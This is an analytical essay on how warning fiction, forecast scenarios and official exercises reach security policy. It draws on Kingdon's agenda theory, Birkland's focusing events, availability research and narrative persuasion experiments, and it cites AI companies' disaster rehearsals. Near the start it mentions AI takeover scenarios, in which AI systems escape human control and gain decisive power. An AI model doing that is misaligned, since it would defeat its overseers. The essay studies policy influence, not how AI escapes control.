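# When fictional scenarios change security policy, and what AI takeover scenarios have and lack

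## How do problems get onto a government's agenda, and where can a story enter?

Some invented stories have helped to change how governments protect their countries. After President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, his administration wrote a new directive on computer security. Most such stories leave no trace in government files. American readers bought many novels about an imagined third world war during Reagan's presidency, but Sarantakes writes in *The Future-War Literature of the Reagan Era* that only a few of the novelists influenced national-security matters, by drawing attention to particular topics, forcing discussions and giving ideas to people in power. Explaining what set those few apart requires knowing how governments take up problems. This also matters in practice because researchers and writers now publish AI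 takeover scenarios, in which AI systems escape human control and gain decisive power, and some of them hope that officials will act on what they read.

Security policy is what a government does to prevent, prepare for or respond to grave harm to the country. It includes defence, intelligence, the control of dangerous weapons and pathogens, and the protection of computer networks. Several kinds of story can influence it. Warning fiction is a novel or film that its maker intends, or its audience takes, as a warning of a real danger. A forecast-style scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its authors offer as a plausible prediction. Governments also write scenarios for official exercises, in which ministers or their staff play their own roles in an invented crisis. These stories reach officials by different routes. Officials take part in an exercise from the start, while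 a film may draw millions of viewers without any minister seeing it.

### Three streams and a window

Most scholars of the subject start with *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984, updated 2013) by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policy-making, mainly on health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Kingdon asked separately why a subject gets onto the agenda, meaning the list of matters officials are paying serious attention to at a given time, and why officials consider some proposals for dealing with it but not others.

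Kingdon built on the work of three organisation scholars, Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who compared universities to garbage cans in 1972. People throw in problems, favoured solutions and occasions for making a decision, and the outcome depends on which of these are in the can at the same time. A solution can exist for years before anyone finds the problem it ends up solving. Kingdon sorted the can's contents into three groups, which he called streams.

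The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials might decide to act on. Officials tolerate many bad conditions and treat only some of them as problems. They may start to treat a condition as a problem when a statistic worsens, when people complain about an existing programme, or after a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event such as a plane crash.

The policy stream carries proposals. Civil servants, academics and staff of interest groups put ideas into circulation, criticise them, and recombine parts of old ones, in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, stress how slow this is compared with the way attention jumps from issue to issue. An idea that strikes specialists as outlandish at first may need years of repetition and amendment before they accept it, a process that Kingdon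 called "softening up". He also found that the ideas which survive tend to pass five tests:

- Specialists think that the proposal could work in practice.
- It fits the values that they hold.
- Its cost is tolerable.
- They expect the public to go along with it.
- They see a reasonable chance that the people in office will be receptive.

The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. Hudson, in *Technical Feasibility*, quotes a definition that requires only that somebody could possibly create or carry out the measure, and adds that groups with something to lose will call a proposal unworkable whether or not it is.

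The politics stream includes election results, the strength of organised interests, the national mood and the make-up of Congress and the executive. Each stream runs to its own timetable, so an election may arrive before any plan is ready, and specialists may refine a plan for a decade without interest from anyone in office. Mucciaroni reads the theory as requiring all three streams. An item does not get onto the agenda if officials see no problem, have no proposal available or face a hostile political climate.

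A policy window is a short period in which somebody can join the three. Some windows open on schedule, with a new administration or the yearly budget, and others open without notice, after a disaster or a resignation. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a summary for campaigners, lists what closes them: officials seem to have fixed the problem, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them.

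Policy entrepreneurs invest time and reputation in attaching a favoured proposal to a problem when a window opens. Kingdon did not think they control events, and compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Windows are brief and proposals take years to mature, so entrepreneurs need to have a proposal ready beforehand.

### Health maintenance organisations, 1970 to 1973

The first case in Kingdon's book concerns the health maintenance organisation, or HMO. An HMO contracts to provide a stated range of care to people who choose to enrol, in return for a fixed payment in advance, and bears at least part of the financial risk. This reverses the usual incentive, because an HMO doesn't earn more by treating people more often.

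The entrepreneur was Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician whose recollections are recorded in the oral history *Paul M. Ellwood, Jr., M.D. In First Person* (Ellwood 2011). In the 1950s he ran the wards of a polio hospital that the new vaccine was about to empty. He and his colleagues turned it into a rehabilitation hospital and discovered that the better they treated their patients, the sooner the beds emptied and the more money they lost. He began to think about payment and incentives. By the late 1960s he had a small research group working on health policy and had advised the Surgeon General's office, but none of this had yet produced a national policy.

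Then, on a flight from Minneapolis to Washington, Ellwood got talking with Tom Joe, a welfare expert he knew. Joe worked for John Veneman, the second-ranking official at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, and offered to introduce them. By Ellwood's account, they met in a Washington hotel room on 5 February 1970. Veneman needed a health policy quickly because Senator Edward Kennedy was preparing a national health insurance plan that threatened to upstage President Nixon, and the administration had no alternative. Veneman had brought a public-health physician to check, as Ellwood later learned, that Ellwood was being honest. They talked into the night and sketched the whole policy.

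The sketch changed as others worked on it. Ellwood wanted doctors to work together in group practices. Lewis Butler, an assistant secretary who joined the meeting, wanted to leave the form to the market and to admit for-profit firms, because non-profit ones would grow too slowly. The American Medical Association disliked group practice, so Butler sent Ellwood to find an arrangement it could accept, and Ellwood came back with one that let independent doctors take part. Ellwood's proposal to measure how patients fared had little appeal to the administration and was dropped.

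The department's secretary, Robert Finch, announced the HMO strategy in March 1970, and Nixon made it a major initiative in his February 1971 health message to Congress, according to *HMOs Competition and Government*. Veneman first tried to put HMOs into Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. He settled the matter with the chairman of the responsible House committee at a barbecue, and the committee then agreed in fifteen minutes, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected the idea. Congress did not pass the HMO Act until 1973, in a different form.

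In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had held the idea for years, and rivalry with Kennedy opened a window in the politics stream. But accounts of the case disagree. Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media*, retell it as a chance encounter with a very senior official in the next seat, after which the idea became policy within weeks. Ellwood's neighbour was an aide he already knew, and although the administration announced the policy within weeks, the law took almost four years. Sledge (2023) questions the part played by the politics of the moment. He argues that health insurance became important to Nixon's agenda because his officials were already redesigning welfare, and each change they considered forced them to think about medical cover too. If Sledge is right, the window was open before Ellwood boarded the plane,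 and Kennedy's plan was at most another reason to hurry.

### Where a story can enter

Ellwood had a proposal and needed an official to take it up. A novelist or film-maker usually has a danger to describe but no policy to propose. Kingdon's scheme had no separate role for such a person until *The Multiple Streams Framework and the problem broker* (Knaggård, 2015) proposed one. A problem broker frames a condition as a public problem and tries to get policy-makers to accept that frame, without necessarily suggesting a solution. Knaggård argues that brokers must combine knowledge, values and emotion to succeed. Fiction readily supplies emotion, but authors vary in their knowledge and in their access to policy-makers, which a broker also needs.

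The problem stream is therefore the natural entry point for warning fiction, but not the only one. A film with a large audience might shift the national mood, which is part of the politics stream. A story whose plot includes a clever countermeasure might add a proposal to the policy stream. A story might even open a policy window by itself, if an imagined disaster can stand in for a focusing event by making the danger easy to call to mind.

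Researchers who study individual cases tend to cite the same few circumstances to explain why a story had an effect. Four of these are specific enough to state as hypotheses, and each fits into Kingdon's scheme.

A *receptive elite reader* is an official with power over the matter who is disposed to take the story seriously. Such readers belong to the politics stream, since officials' beliefs are part of the political climate. The HMO plan had several such people. Remapping Debate's *Managed cost, mismanaged care* reports political scientist Theodore Marmor's view that Ellwood's ideas attracted a group of liberal Republicans from California, including Finch and Butler, who then pressed the ideas on Nixon. Ellwood wrote very little. He told his interviewer that he saw no point in hoping a politician would read an article when he could try to reach the politician directly. Fiction writers mostly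 have to hope that a politician will read their work.

*Good timing* means the story arrives while a window is open or about to open. Timing doesn't belong to any one stream, because a window depends on all of them.

A *concrete mechanism* is a causal chain in the story specific enough for an expert adviser to check. It belongs to the problem stream. An official who reads in a novel that an intruder could enter a certain kind of system by a certain route can ask staff whether that is true, but a novel that leaves the official only with a feeling of dread gives staff nothing to check. Veneman's physician in the hotel room had a similar task.

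An *actionable remedy* is a measure that an identifiable official has the authority and means to order. It belongs to the policy stream, and requiring one is stricter than Kingdon's test of feasibility, because a workable measure can still be beyond the powers of an official alarmed by a story.

Kingdon's theory leaves open whether a story has to include the remedy. If specialists already have a suitable proposal, a story that contains only the danger might be enough, as long as a policy entrepreneur connects the two. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the AI policy writer gabsherm, collects examples of legislation after a crisis that fit this picture. In 2022, after the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents that drew heavily on recommendations an official commission had published nine months before the hack became public. The financial rescue of 2008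 passed within days, and a three-page Treasury proposal drafted months earlier set its terms. If stories work the same way as these crises, the people who write them may matter less than whoever has a proposal ready.

### What the theory leaves open

Scholars have cited Kingdon's book far more often than they have tested it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, of which 334 applied it. Cairney and Jones examined 41 applications closely. A leading advocate of the approach had picked most of these to show it at its best, but Cairney and Jones still judged that few connected their case to wider theory more than superficially. They attributed this partly to how easy the theory is to use, since a researcher can read a chapter or two of Kingdon and write up a case.

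The most damaging criticism is that no case could count against the theory. Mucciaroni asks the reader to imagine government giving serious attention to a condition that no official regards as a problem. This cannot happen, because giving a condition serious attention is what it means for officials to regard it as a problem. Windows have the same flaw. An analyst who sees that policy changed infers that a window was open, and one who sees no change infers that the window was shut or that nobody used it in time. Unless analysts can identify a window before they know the result, saying "the timing was right" only repeats that the policy changed. *John W. Kingdon*, a chapter on the book, treats the window and the joining of the streams as potentially the book's most difficult parts in theory.

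Mucciaroni also thinks the theory is better at explaining when an agenda changes than why, because it covers factors that change often, such as crises and election results, but leaves out those that rarely change, such as political culture and the design of institutions. Poverty, for example, stayed off the American agenda for decades because people assumed that nothing could be done about it or that the poor were to blame. He doubts that the streams are as separate as Kingdon supposed, since experts consider what politicians want when they shape proposals, and advocates look for problems that suit their solutions.

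Anyone who applies the four conditions carelessly will repeat the first of these faults, for example by calling a president receptive because he acted. Receptiveness has to be judged from evidence that predates the event, such as earlier speeches or a known interest in the subject. Good timing has to be judged from something like a review already in progress or a budget about to close.

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) surveys later attempts to repair the theory along these lines. Cairney and Zahariadis turned the streams into five propositions with measurable indicators. For example, a problem is more likely to reach the agenda after a sudden change in a social indicator, and a proposal does better when the governing party "owns" the issue and organised opposition is weak. Windows vary in size and duration, and entrepreneurs vary in persistence, access and skill at building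 coalitions. At least in principle, a researcher can assess all of these before knowing the outcome.

In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues proposed another revision, which divides the policy window in two. In the agenda window, an entrepreneur joins a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal has to get past whoever can block it, so party numbers and vetoes matter. The HMO plan got through the agenda window within weeks, then had to get past the Senate Finance Committee in the decision window.

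It is uncertain how far any of this applies to security. Kingdon studied health and transport, and in the count by DeLeo and colleagues, health, governance and the environment account for about two-thirds of the applications. Defence, foreign relations, emergency services and a dozen other fields together make up less than a fifth. At least one feature of security policy ought to favour stories. A president or minister can often act by directive, without a committee's approval, so convincing one reader may achieve more than it would in health care. But much of the relevant argument is secret, and an outside author may never learn which proposals are under discussion.

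### Five degrees of influence

Claims that a story "changed policy" often conflate effects that happen at different times and need different proof. It helps to separate five degrees of influence.

| Degree | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials read, watch or discuss the story | Diaries, letters, screening records, remarks from the time |
| Agenda | Officials begin serious work on the problem | A request for a briefing, a meeting record or a commissioned study, dated after the story and citing it |
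| Choice of proposal | Officials favour one measure over others because of the story | Successive drafts, or minutes in which the story bears on the choice |
| Decision | Somebody with authority adopts the measure | The signed directive, law or budget line, with papers that connect it to the earlier steps |
| Implementation | Agencies carry the measure out | Spending, staff, rules in force, later audits |

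Sarantakes's novelists, who drew attention to topics, forced discussions and gave ideas to people in power, fit roughly into the first three rows. Each further step is harder. On the gap between the first two, Signé cites a study by Daniel Schiff, which found that American policy-makers' attention to AI followed public attention on social media when the talk was of economics but not when it was of ethics. The last step can go wrong even after a law passes. Ellwood got his law but thinks it failed, because the adopted plan let in for-profit firms and loose associations of independent doctors and did not require results to be measured. Enrolment rose from under 10 million in 1980 to 81 million in 2000, and a public backlash followed. Ellwood has a stake in this account, since others had overruled him or he had given way on each of the three points he lists as mistakes. Even so, if success were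 measured by laws passed, his campaign would count as a complete success.

Dated documents deserve more weight than anyone's memory. Ellwood gives two dates for the hotel meeting where the name was coined: February 1970 in the oral history, and May in an interview with the trade magazine Managed Care, *New Optimism from the 'Father of the HMO'*. Finch had announced the strategy in March, so a meeting in May could hardly have produced it. Ellwood had no reason to mislead anybody about the month. People remember causes in a convenient order, and a story about a film or novel that changed a president's mind is the sort that improves with retelling. Testimony from the time is worth more than testimony from decades later, especially from someone with nothing to gain from the story's fame.

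Sledge's argument about welfare reform shows how to check whether a policy was already under way. If officials had begun drafting a measure before the story reached them, the story may have sped it up or supplied a useful anecdote, but it cannot have put the matter on the agenda. A strong claim of influence of any degree needs a date for the story's arrival, a record of where the work stood on that date, and a later change that the existing work would not explain. Few cases will fully meet that standard, especially where the files remain secret. When a case falls short, it is more honest to claim a lower degree of influence.

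Even a long list of well-documented successes would not show that any of the four conditions matters, because we would also need to know how many ignored stories met them. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten stories changed policy and nine of them had a concrete mechanism. If officials ignored a hundred other stories, and ninety of those also had a concrete mechanism, then 9 of the 99 stories with a mechanism succeeded, as did 1 of the 11 without one. Both rates are about 9 per cent, so the mechanism made no difference. If only ten of the ignored stories had a mechanism, the rates would be 9 in 19 with one and 1 in 91 without, and the condition would look very important. The same problem applies to gabsherm's examples, which are all laws that passed and so don't show how many ready drafts went unused during a crisis.

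A single well-documented case in which a story changed policy without a given condition shows that the condition is not strictly necessary. Any other conclusion about which conditions matter requires studying failures as well. Failures are harder to find, because an official who reads a novel and does nothing seldom leaves a record of it. The most useful ones are vivid, well-informed warnings that certainly reached people in power, since these are similar enough to the successes that the remaining differences could help explain why they failed.

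## Can an imagined disaster do the work of a real one?

A disaster can get officials' attention within hours, while a warning about the same danger may wait for years. A vivid enough story could also open a policy window, depending on which features of a real disaster make officials pay attention. The political scientist Thomas Birkland has been trying to identify those features since the 1990s.

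### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon applied the term "focusing event" to a crisis or disaster, to a symbol that suddenly catches on, and to a policy-maker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, limits the term to crises and disasters, because they happen at a definite time and place. He defines a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm, affects a particular community (people who share a place or an interest), and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. The main players in the field also can't plan it in advance to gain an advantage, which rules out a protest rally. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until afterwards, and in his own work he looked at the two years that followed.

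For his book *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reported that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups often mobilised afterwards, some to widen the argument and others to contain it, and the outcome varied with the make-up of the policy community and the nature of the event. Advocates of change argue that the disaster proves existing policy has failed and that their own proposal would have prevented the disaster or limited the damage. Without such advocates, an event may not change policy. Birkland thinks events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not create new policies by themselves.

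Visible harm helps the advocates. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 shocked Americans partly because television showed them oil-covered animals in the Alaskan wilderness. Birkland suspects that a spill in an industrial area would have seemed like further damage to an already damaged place. Harm that people cannot see, or cannot trace to a cause, has less effect. At a 2026 conference covered in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute recalled that there was not enough evidence to support action on social media's harm to children until whistleblowers' reports and internal company studies came out. Another speaker, Simon MacDougall, observed that the biggest shock is not always the one that brings new rules.

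### How much of the definition a story can meet

A story can reach the public suddenly. According to Lawson's *The Day After 2* (2026), *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war, reached 100 million Americans when it aired in 1983. Few novels spread that fast. It is harder for a story to be rare, because films and novels about catastrophe come out every year and compete with each other.

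A film can also show officials and the public the same disaster at once, which makes it hard for anyone to keep the issue quiet. *The Day After* did not quite do this, because President Reagan saw it before the broadcast, and an official who sees a film early has time to prepare an answer.

A story can depict the destruction of a real town, but the town's residents have lost nothing and have no reason to organise. Stories are also always planned. The author chooses the subject and often the release date. When a government or company runs an exercise, the planner is itself one of the main organisations in the field.

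A story does not meet the clause on harm at all, and that clause probably matters most. Opponents of regulation can dispute the cause of a real oil spill or the cost of a remedy, but they cannot deny that the spill happened, as they can when it occurs only in a novel.

Warning fiction therefore falls outside Birkland's definition, but it fits the two items he removed from Kingdon's list, symbols and personal experience. A film can supply a symbol, and absorption in a novel is at least something like personal experience. Kingdon thought that symbols reinforce people's vague existing concerns. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medical technology. If stories work the same way, they should more often strengthen an existing concern than start a new one.

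Birkland has also come to doubt that real disasters have as clear a meaning as he once assumed. A large event becomes a symbol too, and each side gives it the meaning that suits its aims. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, different countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power. A story has an advantage here because its author decides what caused the catastrophe and can show readers that cause, though they still have to believe it could operate in the real world.

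### Why an imagined event can seem likely

The availability heuristic may partly explain how they come to believe it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

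In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of a word or as the third. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, and 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third.

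In another experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, and on average recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

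Anyone can check the answers to these questions by counting. The probability of a nuclear war can't be checked this way, and for such events Tversky and Kahneman offered a conjecture rather than an experiment. They suggested that people judge how likely a unique event is by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, and if one especially compelling story does, it seems probable. They thought many readers would have noticed this effect in themselves after seeing a film that vividly showed an accident starting a nuclear war. They compared it to the temporary rise in a person's sense of danger after seeing an overturned car. If a film's effect is just as temporary, it may well be gone by the time officials have a proposal to consider.

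Tversky and Kahneman also cited the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing land on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. This is probably the best psychological argument for warning fiction, which can give readers an example of something they have not experienced. But they added that a compelling scenario can stop people thinking of others, particularly ones that end differently. A novel that helps an official imagine one kind of attack may make other kinds harder to imagine.

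Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether merely imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. He then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the championship the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predicted season records did not differ.

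In both experiments, Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the imagined outcome, and this made no difference. If the same is true of officials, a carefully built causal chain will not make a story more believable to those who aren't experts. A concrete mechanism would then matter mainly because an expert adviser can check it.

These results are weak evidence about security policy. Carroll's students thought about an election and a football season, both familiar kinds of event, and he measured what they expected, not what they were prepared to do. In the second experiment, the effect appeared in one prediction but not in a closely related one.

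People may be willing to pay to remove a danger even if they don't think it likely. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked what people would pay to eliminate a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water. The answers did not vary even though the risk varied tenfold. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments neglect probabilities in the same way when the public is frightened. This helps anyone who wants action on a remote but terrible danger, whether the danger is real or imaginary.

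### From one reader to many

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a belief about a risk can spread from person to person until it puts pressure on government. Some people adopt the belief because they take other people's apparent alarm as information, while others hide their doubts to stay on good terms with everyone else. Both make the alarm look more widespread, which persuades or silences still more people. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs try to start these cascades to advance their own agendas. Cascades sometimes benefit society and sometimes harm it, so Kuran and Sunstein propose safeguards, including new government bodies.

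A popular film is well suited to starting a cascade because it gives millions of people the same example in the same week. But Kuran and Sunstein were writing about mass pressure over products, consumption and the environment. Where security policy is made in secret, a cascade would have to spread through a much smaller group of officials, contractors and journalists. That group might be easier to alarm, since its members listen to one another. They could also easily mistake agreement for independent confirmation when most of them got the idea from the same source.

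Daniel and Musgrave (2017) argue in *Synthetic Experiences* that people absorbed in a novel or film come away with "synthetic experiences", which they use to interpret real situations much as they use things they have lived through or studied. An official may at first respond to an unexpected event as if it resembled one in a story. Their main case is Tom Clancy, the thriller writer whose books American politicians cited in Congress. They do not claim that any single book has a large effect on a whole population.

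Their critics replied in a symposium, *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019). David Sylvan objected that officials who quoted Clancy may have read him because they already agreed with him. Kathleen Brennan thought that choosing Clancy biased the test, since he was already well known to be popular with conservatives in power. Valerie Hudson pointed out that an official can use a story to persuade colleagues only if they know it. In 2003 the Pentagon screened *The Battle of Algiers*, a film about the French fight against Algerian insurgents, because so few officers had seen it.

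Daniel and Musgrave answered that they had deliberately picked a hard case, because sceptics would expect fiction to matter least at the top of government and on questions of war. That answers part of Brennan's complaint but not Sylvan's. Even a senior official who quotes a novel in support of a policy may have favoured the policy before reading the novel. Daniel and Musgrave accept that measuring the size of the effect will take further studies, including experiments.

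### Thirty years of imagined cyber-attacks

Cybersecurity is a longer test, because Americans have held exercises simulating cyber disasters since the 1990s. Lawson, a communication scholar, counts these exercises as fiction, along with films and novels, and calls each work "official" or "nonofficial" depending on whether a government or an outsider produced it.

In the early 1990s RAND, the research organisation that helped to invent the modern wargame, named its "Day After" method after the 1983 film and ran a series of cyber wargames. It published one of the better-known studies in 1996 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the scenario, a crisis in the Middle East leads Iran to launch devastating cyber-attacks on its neighbours and the United States. The study was meant to explore how DARPA should invest in security research, so the scenario was tied to a decision that the agency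 had the power to make.

Lawson also lists Eligible Receiver and Cyber ShockWave, two very different exercises. In Eligible Receiver, held in 1997, a National Security Agency team played the enemy and broke into Defense Department networks. Much of the wider crisis was invented, but the break-ins were real, and the Pentagon learned from them that its networks could be breached. In Cyber ShockWave, held in 2010, former senior officials played a cabinet in a crisis for a television audience. The exercise could show how they might react to a scripted attack, but not whether the attack would work.

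Lawson thinks the cyber debate has always followed one script, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because such serious people are worried about it. Kuran and Sunstein think alarm spreads in much the same way. Lawson adds that the people telling the story usually stand to benefit from the policy it supports, and he compares many exercises to marketing. He says the script has failed and that such stories often backfire, to nobody's benefit.

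As evidence against the RAND scenario, he notes that the United States is now at war with Iran and that cyber-attacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. This weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the war is not over and American networks have had thirty years to improve since 1996. Warnings like RAND's may have prompted some of that improvement, in which case the prediction looks mistaken partly because people heeded it.

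It is also unclear what the scenarios failed to do, since they may have helped to keep cyber-security on the agenda without producing any particular law. One comparison does favour real events, because the law on reporting cyber incidents came only after the SolarWinds hack, more than two decades after the first of these exercises. A single law cannot settle the matter, but it fits the view that imagined attacks build support for legislation that passes only after a real attack.

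If cyber scenarios have backfired, psychology suggests that one reason may be that officials who repeatedly rehearse one sort of catastrophe neglect others, as Tversky and Kahneman's remark about compelling scenarios implies. Repetition also removes the rarity that Birkland's definition requires, and audiences may stop believing in a disaster that people have forecast for decades. Both explanations are plausible, but neither proves that harm occurred.

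### Rehearsing the day after an AI disaster

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophe involving AI. They mainly had in mind a cyber-attack that cut off financial services, the internet, electricity or water, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. Several insiders expected a major incident within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, according to the text Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026).

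Five days later Lawson described this as the old cyber script with a new subject. He argued that members of Congress are the real audience for such scenarios, since Axios had described the planning as focused mainly on "racing to educate" them. He objected to companies using a frightening story to shape the rules that will govern them. He did not object to contingency planning itself, and quoted Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable.

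The report supports part of this. It says the executives believe that regulation cannot pass now, and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. Planners assume that Democrats, stronger after the midterm elections, would then move quickly against AI. The companies are behaving like policy entrepreneurs, but they don't seem to expect their scenario to open the policy window. Although they have good access to Congress and strong reasons to tell a frightening story well, they are planning on the assumption that only a real disaster will lead to regulation.

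The best reply to Lawson is that rehearsal, whatever its effect on the agenda, improves the response to a real emergency. A team that works through an invented power cut may discover that nobody knows who to call, or that two agencies each think the other is in charge. It can fix these problems straight away, and the fixes will be useful in many other emergencies.

The federal government held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (HS Today) describes a four-hour session at a Microsoft building in Virginia, run by a branch of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through an attack on a system that used AI and practised sharing information. The organisers planned to use the results in a written guide to handling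 such incidents. Officials and company executives praised the exercise as a way to strengthen future responses, but they were its hosts and participants, and no real incident had yet tested what they learned. Comparing how organisations with and without such practice handled similar attacks would provide better evidence.

An exercise of that kind can be worthwhile even if the scenario is unlikely and no legislator hears of it. A scenario meant to persuade Congress needs more support, because legislators have to decide whether the danger is real and whether the proposed law would reduce it. If a company uses the same scenario to run a drill and to argue for a law, the drill's usefulness is not evidence that the law is a good one.

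## How much does fiction change political attitudes?

Anyone who uses a scenario to persuade legislators, or writes a novel to alarm them, assumes that a story can change what people think a government should do. Researchers usually test this by giving one group a story and another group something else or nothing, then comparing their questionnaire answers. On average, stories change attitudes modestly. The effect depends a good deal on the subject and on how familiar the audience already is with it.

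### Absorption in a story

Much of this research relies on the idea of narrative transportation, which means absorption in a story through attention, imagery and feeling. Green and Brock (2000) made the idea measurable in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They borrowed the image of travel from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, in which a reader leaves the real world, loses touch with parts of it for a while, and comes back somewhat changed.

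Green and Brock proposed three ways that being absorbed in a story could change beliefs. Readers may argue with the story less because they don't want to interrupt it. Vivid imagery may make the events feel like direct experience, from which people form strong attitudes. Readers may also grow attached to characters and give more weight to those characters' experiences and opinions. In ordinary persuasion, people weigh an argument against other things they know, which an absorbed reader has temporarily put aside.

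The transportation scale has 15 statements, each rated from one to seven, so totals run from 15 to 105. One statement is "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended", and four concern mental images of particular characters or things in the story. The main test story, "Murder at the Mall", came from a bestselling book about how people die and describes a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping centre. In one comparison, students who read it scored 74 on average, while those who read a version in which a clown blowing bubbles gives the girl a fit of giggles scored 62.

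Green and Brock ran three experiments with the murder story. Each time, they divided the students into more and less absorbed halves and compared their beliefs. In the combined results, the more absorbed students thought stabbings were more common, were more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, and believed less strongly that the world is just. The story implies these beliefs but doesn't argue for them. In the second experiment, 69 students also went back through the text and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages each, compared with more than ten for the less absorbed half.

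A comparison like this can't show whether the beliefs or the absorption came first. People who already think the world is violent might become more absorbed in a violent story, much as politicians who quoted Tom Clancy may have read him because they agreed with him. To test this, Green and Brock recorded the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks before they took part, and found that those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

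They also tried to control absorption directly, by telling some students to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade reader. This hardly worked with the murder story, and several students said they got caught up in it and forgot the task. It worked better in the fourth experiment, which used a milder story about a boy and his dog who are starving on an iceberg and choose not to eat each other. The students looking for difficult words scored 59 for absorption, against 64 for those who read normally. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the story's view of loyalty averaged 4.65 among the students looking for difficult words, 4.86 among the normal readers and 4.50 among students who had not read the story.

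This is the paper's best evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs. But the gap between 4.65 and 4.86 is small, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). The beliefs were also about friendship and loyalty, which have few organised opponents.

Labeling a story as fiction did not consistently change its effect on readers' beliefs. Green and Brock told some students they were reading a short story, others a newspaper report, and in one experiment others a doctor's dream. Many students later misremembered the label, which might have explained the result, so in the fourth experiment Green and Brock made students confirm it before they started reading. Nearly all of them then remembered the label, and it still made no difference to their beliefs.

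Students who enjoy thinking hard were as susceptible to the story as other students, and they circled no more passages that seemed false. If officials are similar, being analytical will not protect them. Readers absorbed in a story are also unlikely to check whether each event would lead to the next, which is another reason to leave that check to an adviser.

Plausibility may still help a story to absorb its readers. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read a story about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those who found it more realistic were also more absorbed. The link could run in either direction, since readers who are enjoying a story may forgive its improbabilities. It is also risky to compare films with novels on the scale used to measure absorption. In *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives*, 125 people received the same story either as text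 or on video, and the pattern of answers differed enough between the formats that the same score may not mean the same thing in both.

### The size of the average effect

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 77 experimental comparisons from work that appeared between 2009 and 2020. The comparisons involved films, television and radio dramas, and had more than 24,000 participants. In the 63 that compared a story with an unrelated message or nothing, the stories moved attitudes in the intended direction by 0.276 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the people who have not seen a film support a measure, an effect of this size would raise support among viewers to about 61 per cent.

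Laboratory experiments produced an average effect of 0.32 across all outcomes, but field experiments, which are closer to ordinary viewing, produced only 0.11. In the same imaginary example, the field figure would raise support from 50 per cent to about 54, and the margin of error is wide enough to include no effect. A president watching a film on a Saturday night is more like a viewer in a field experiment than one in a laboratory, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

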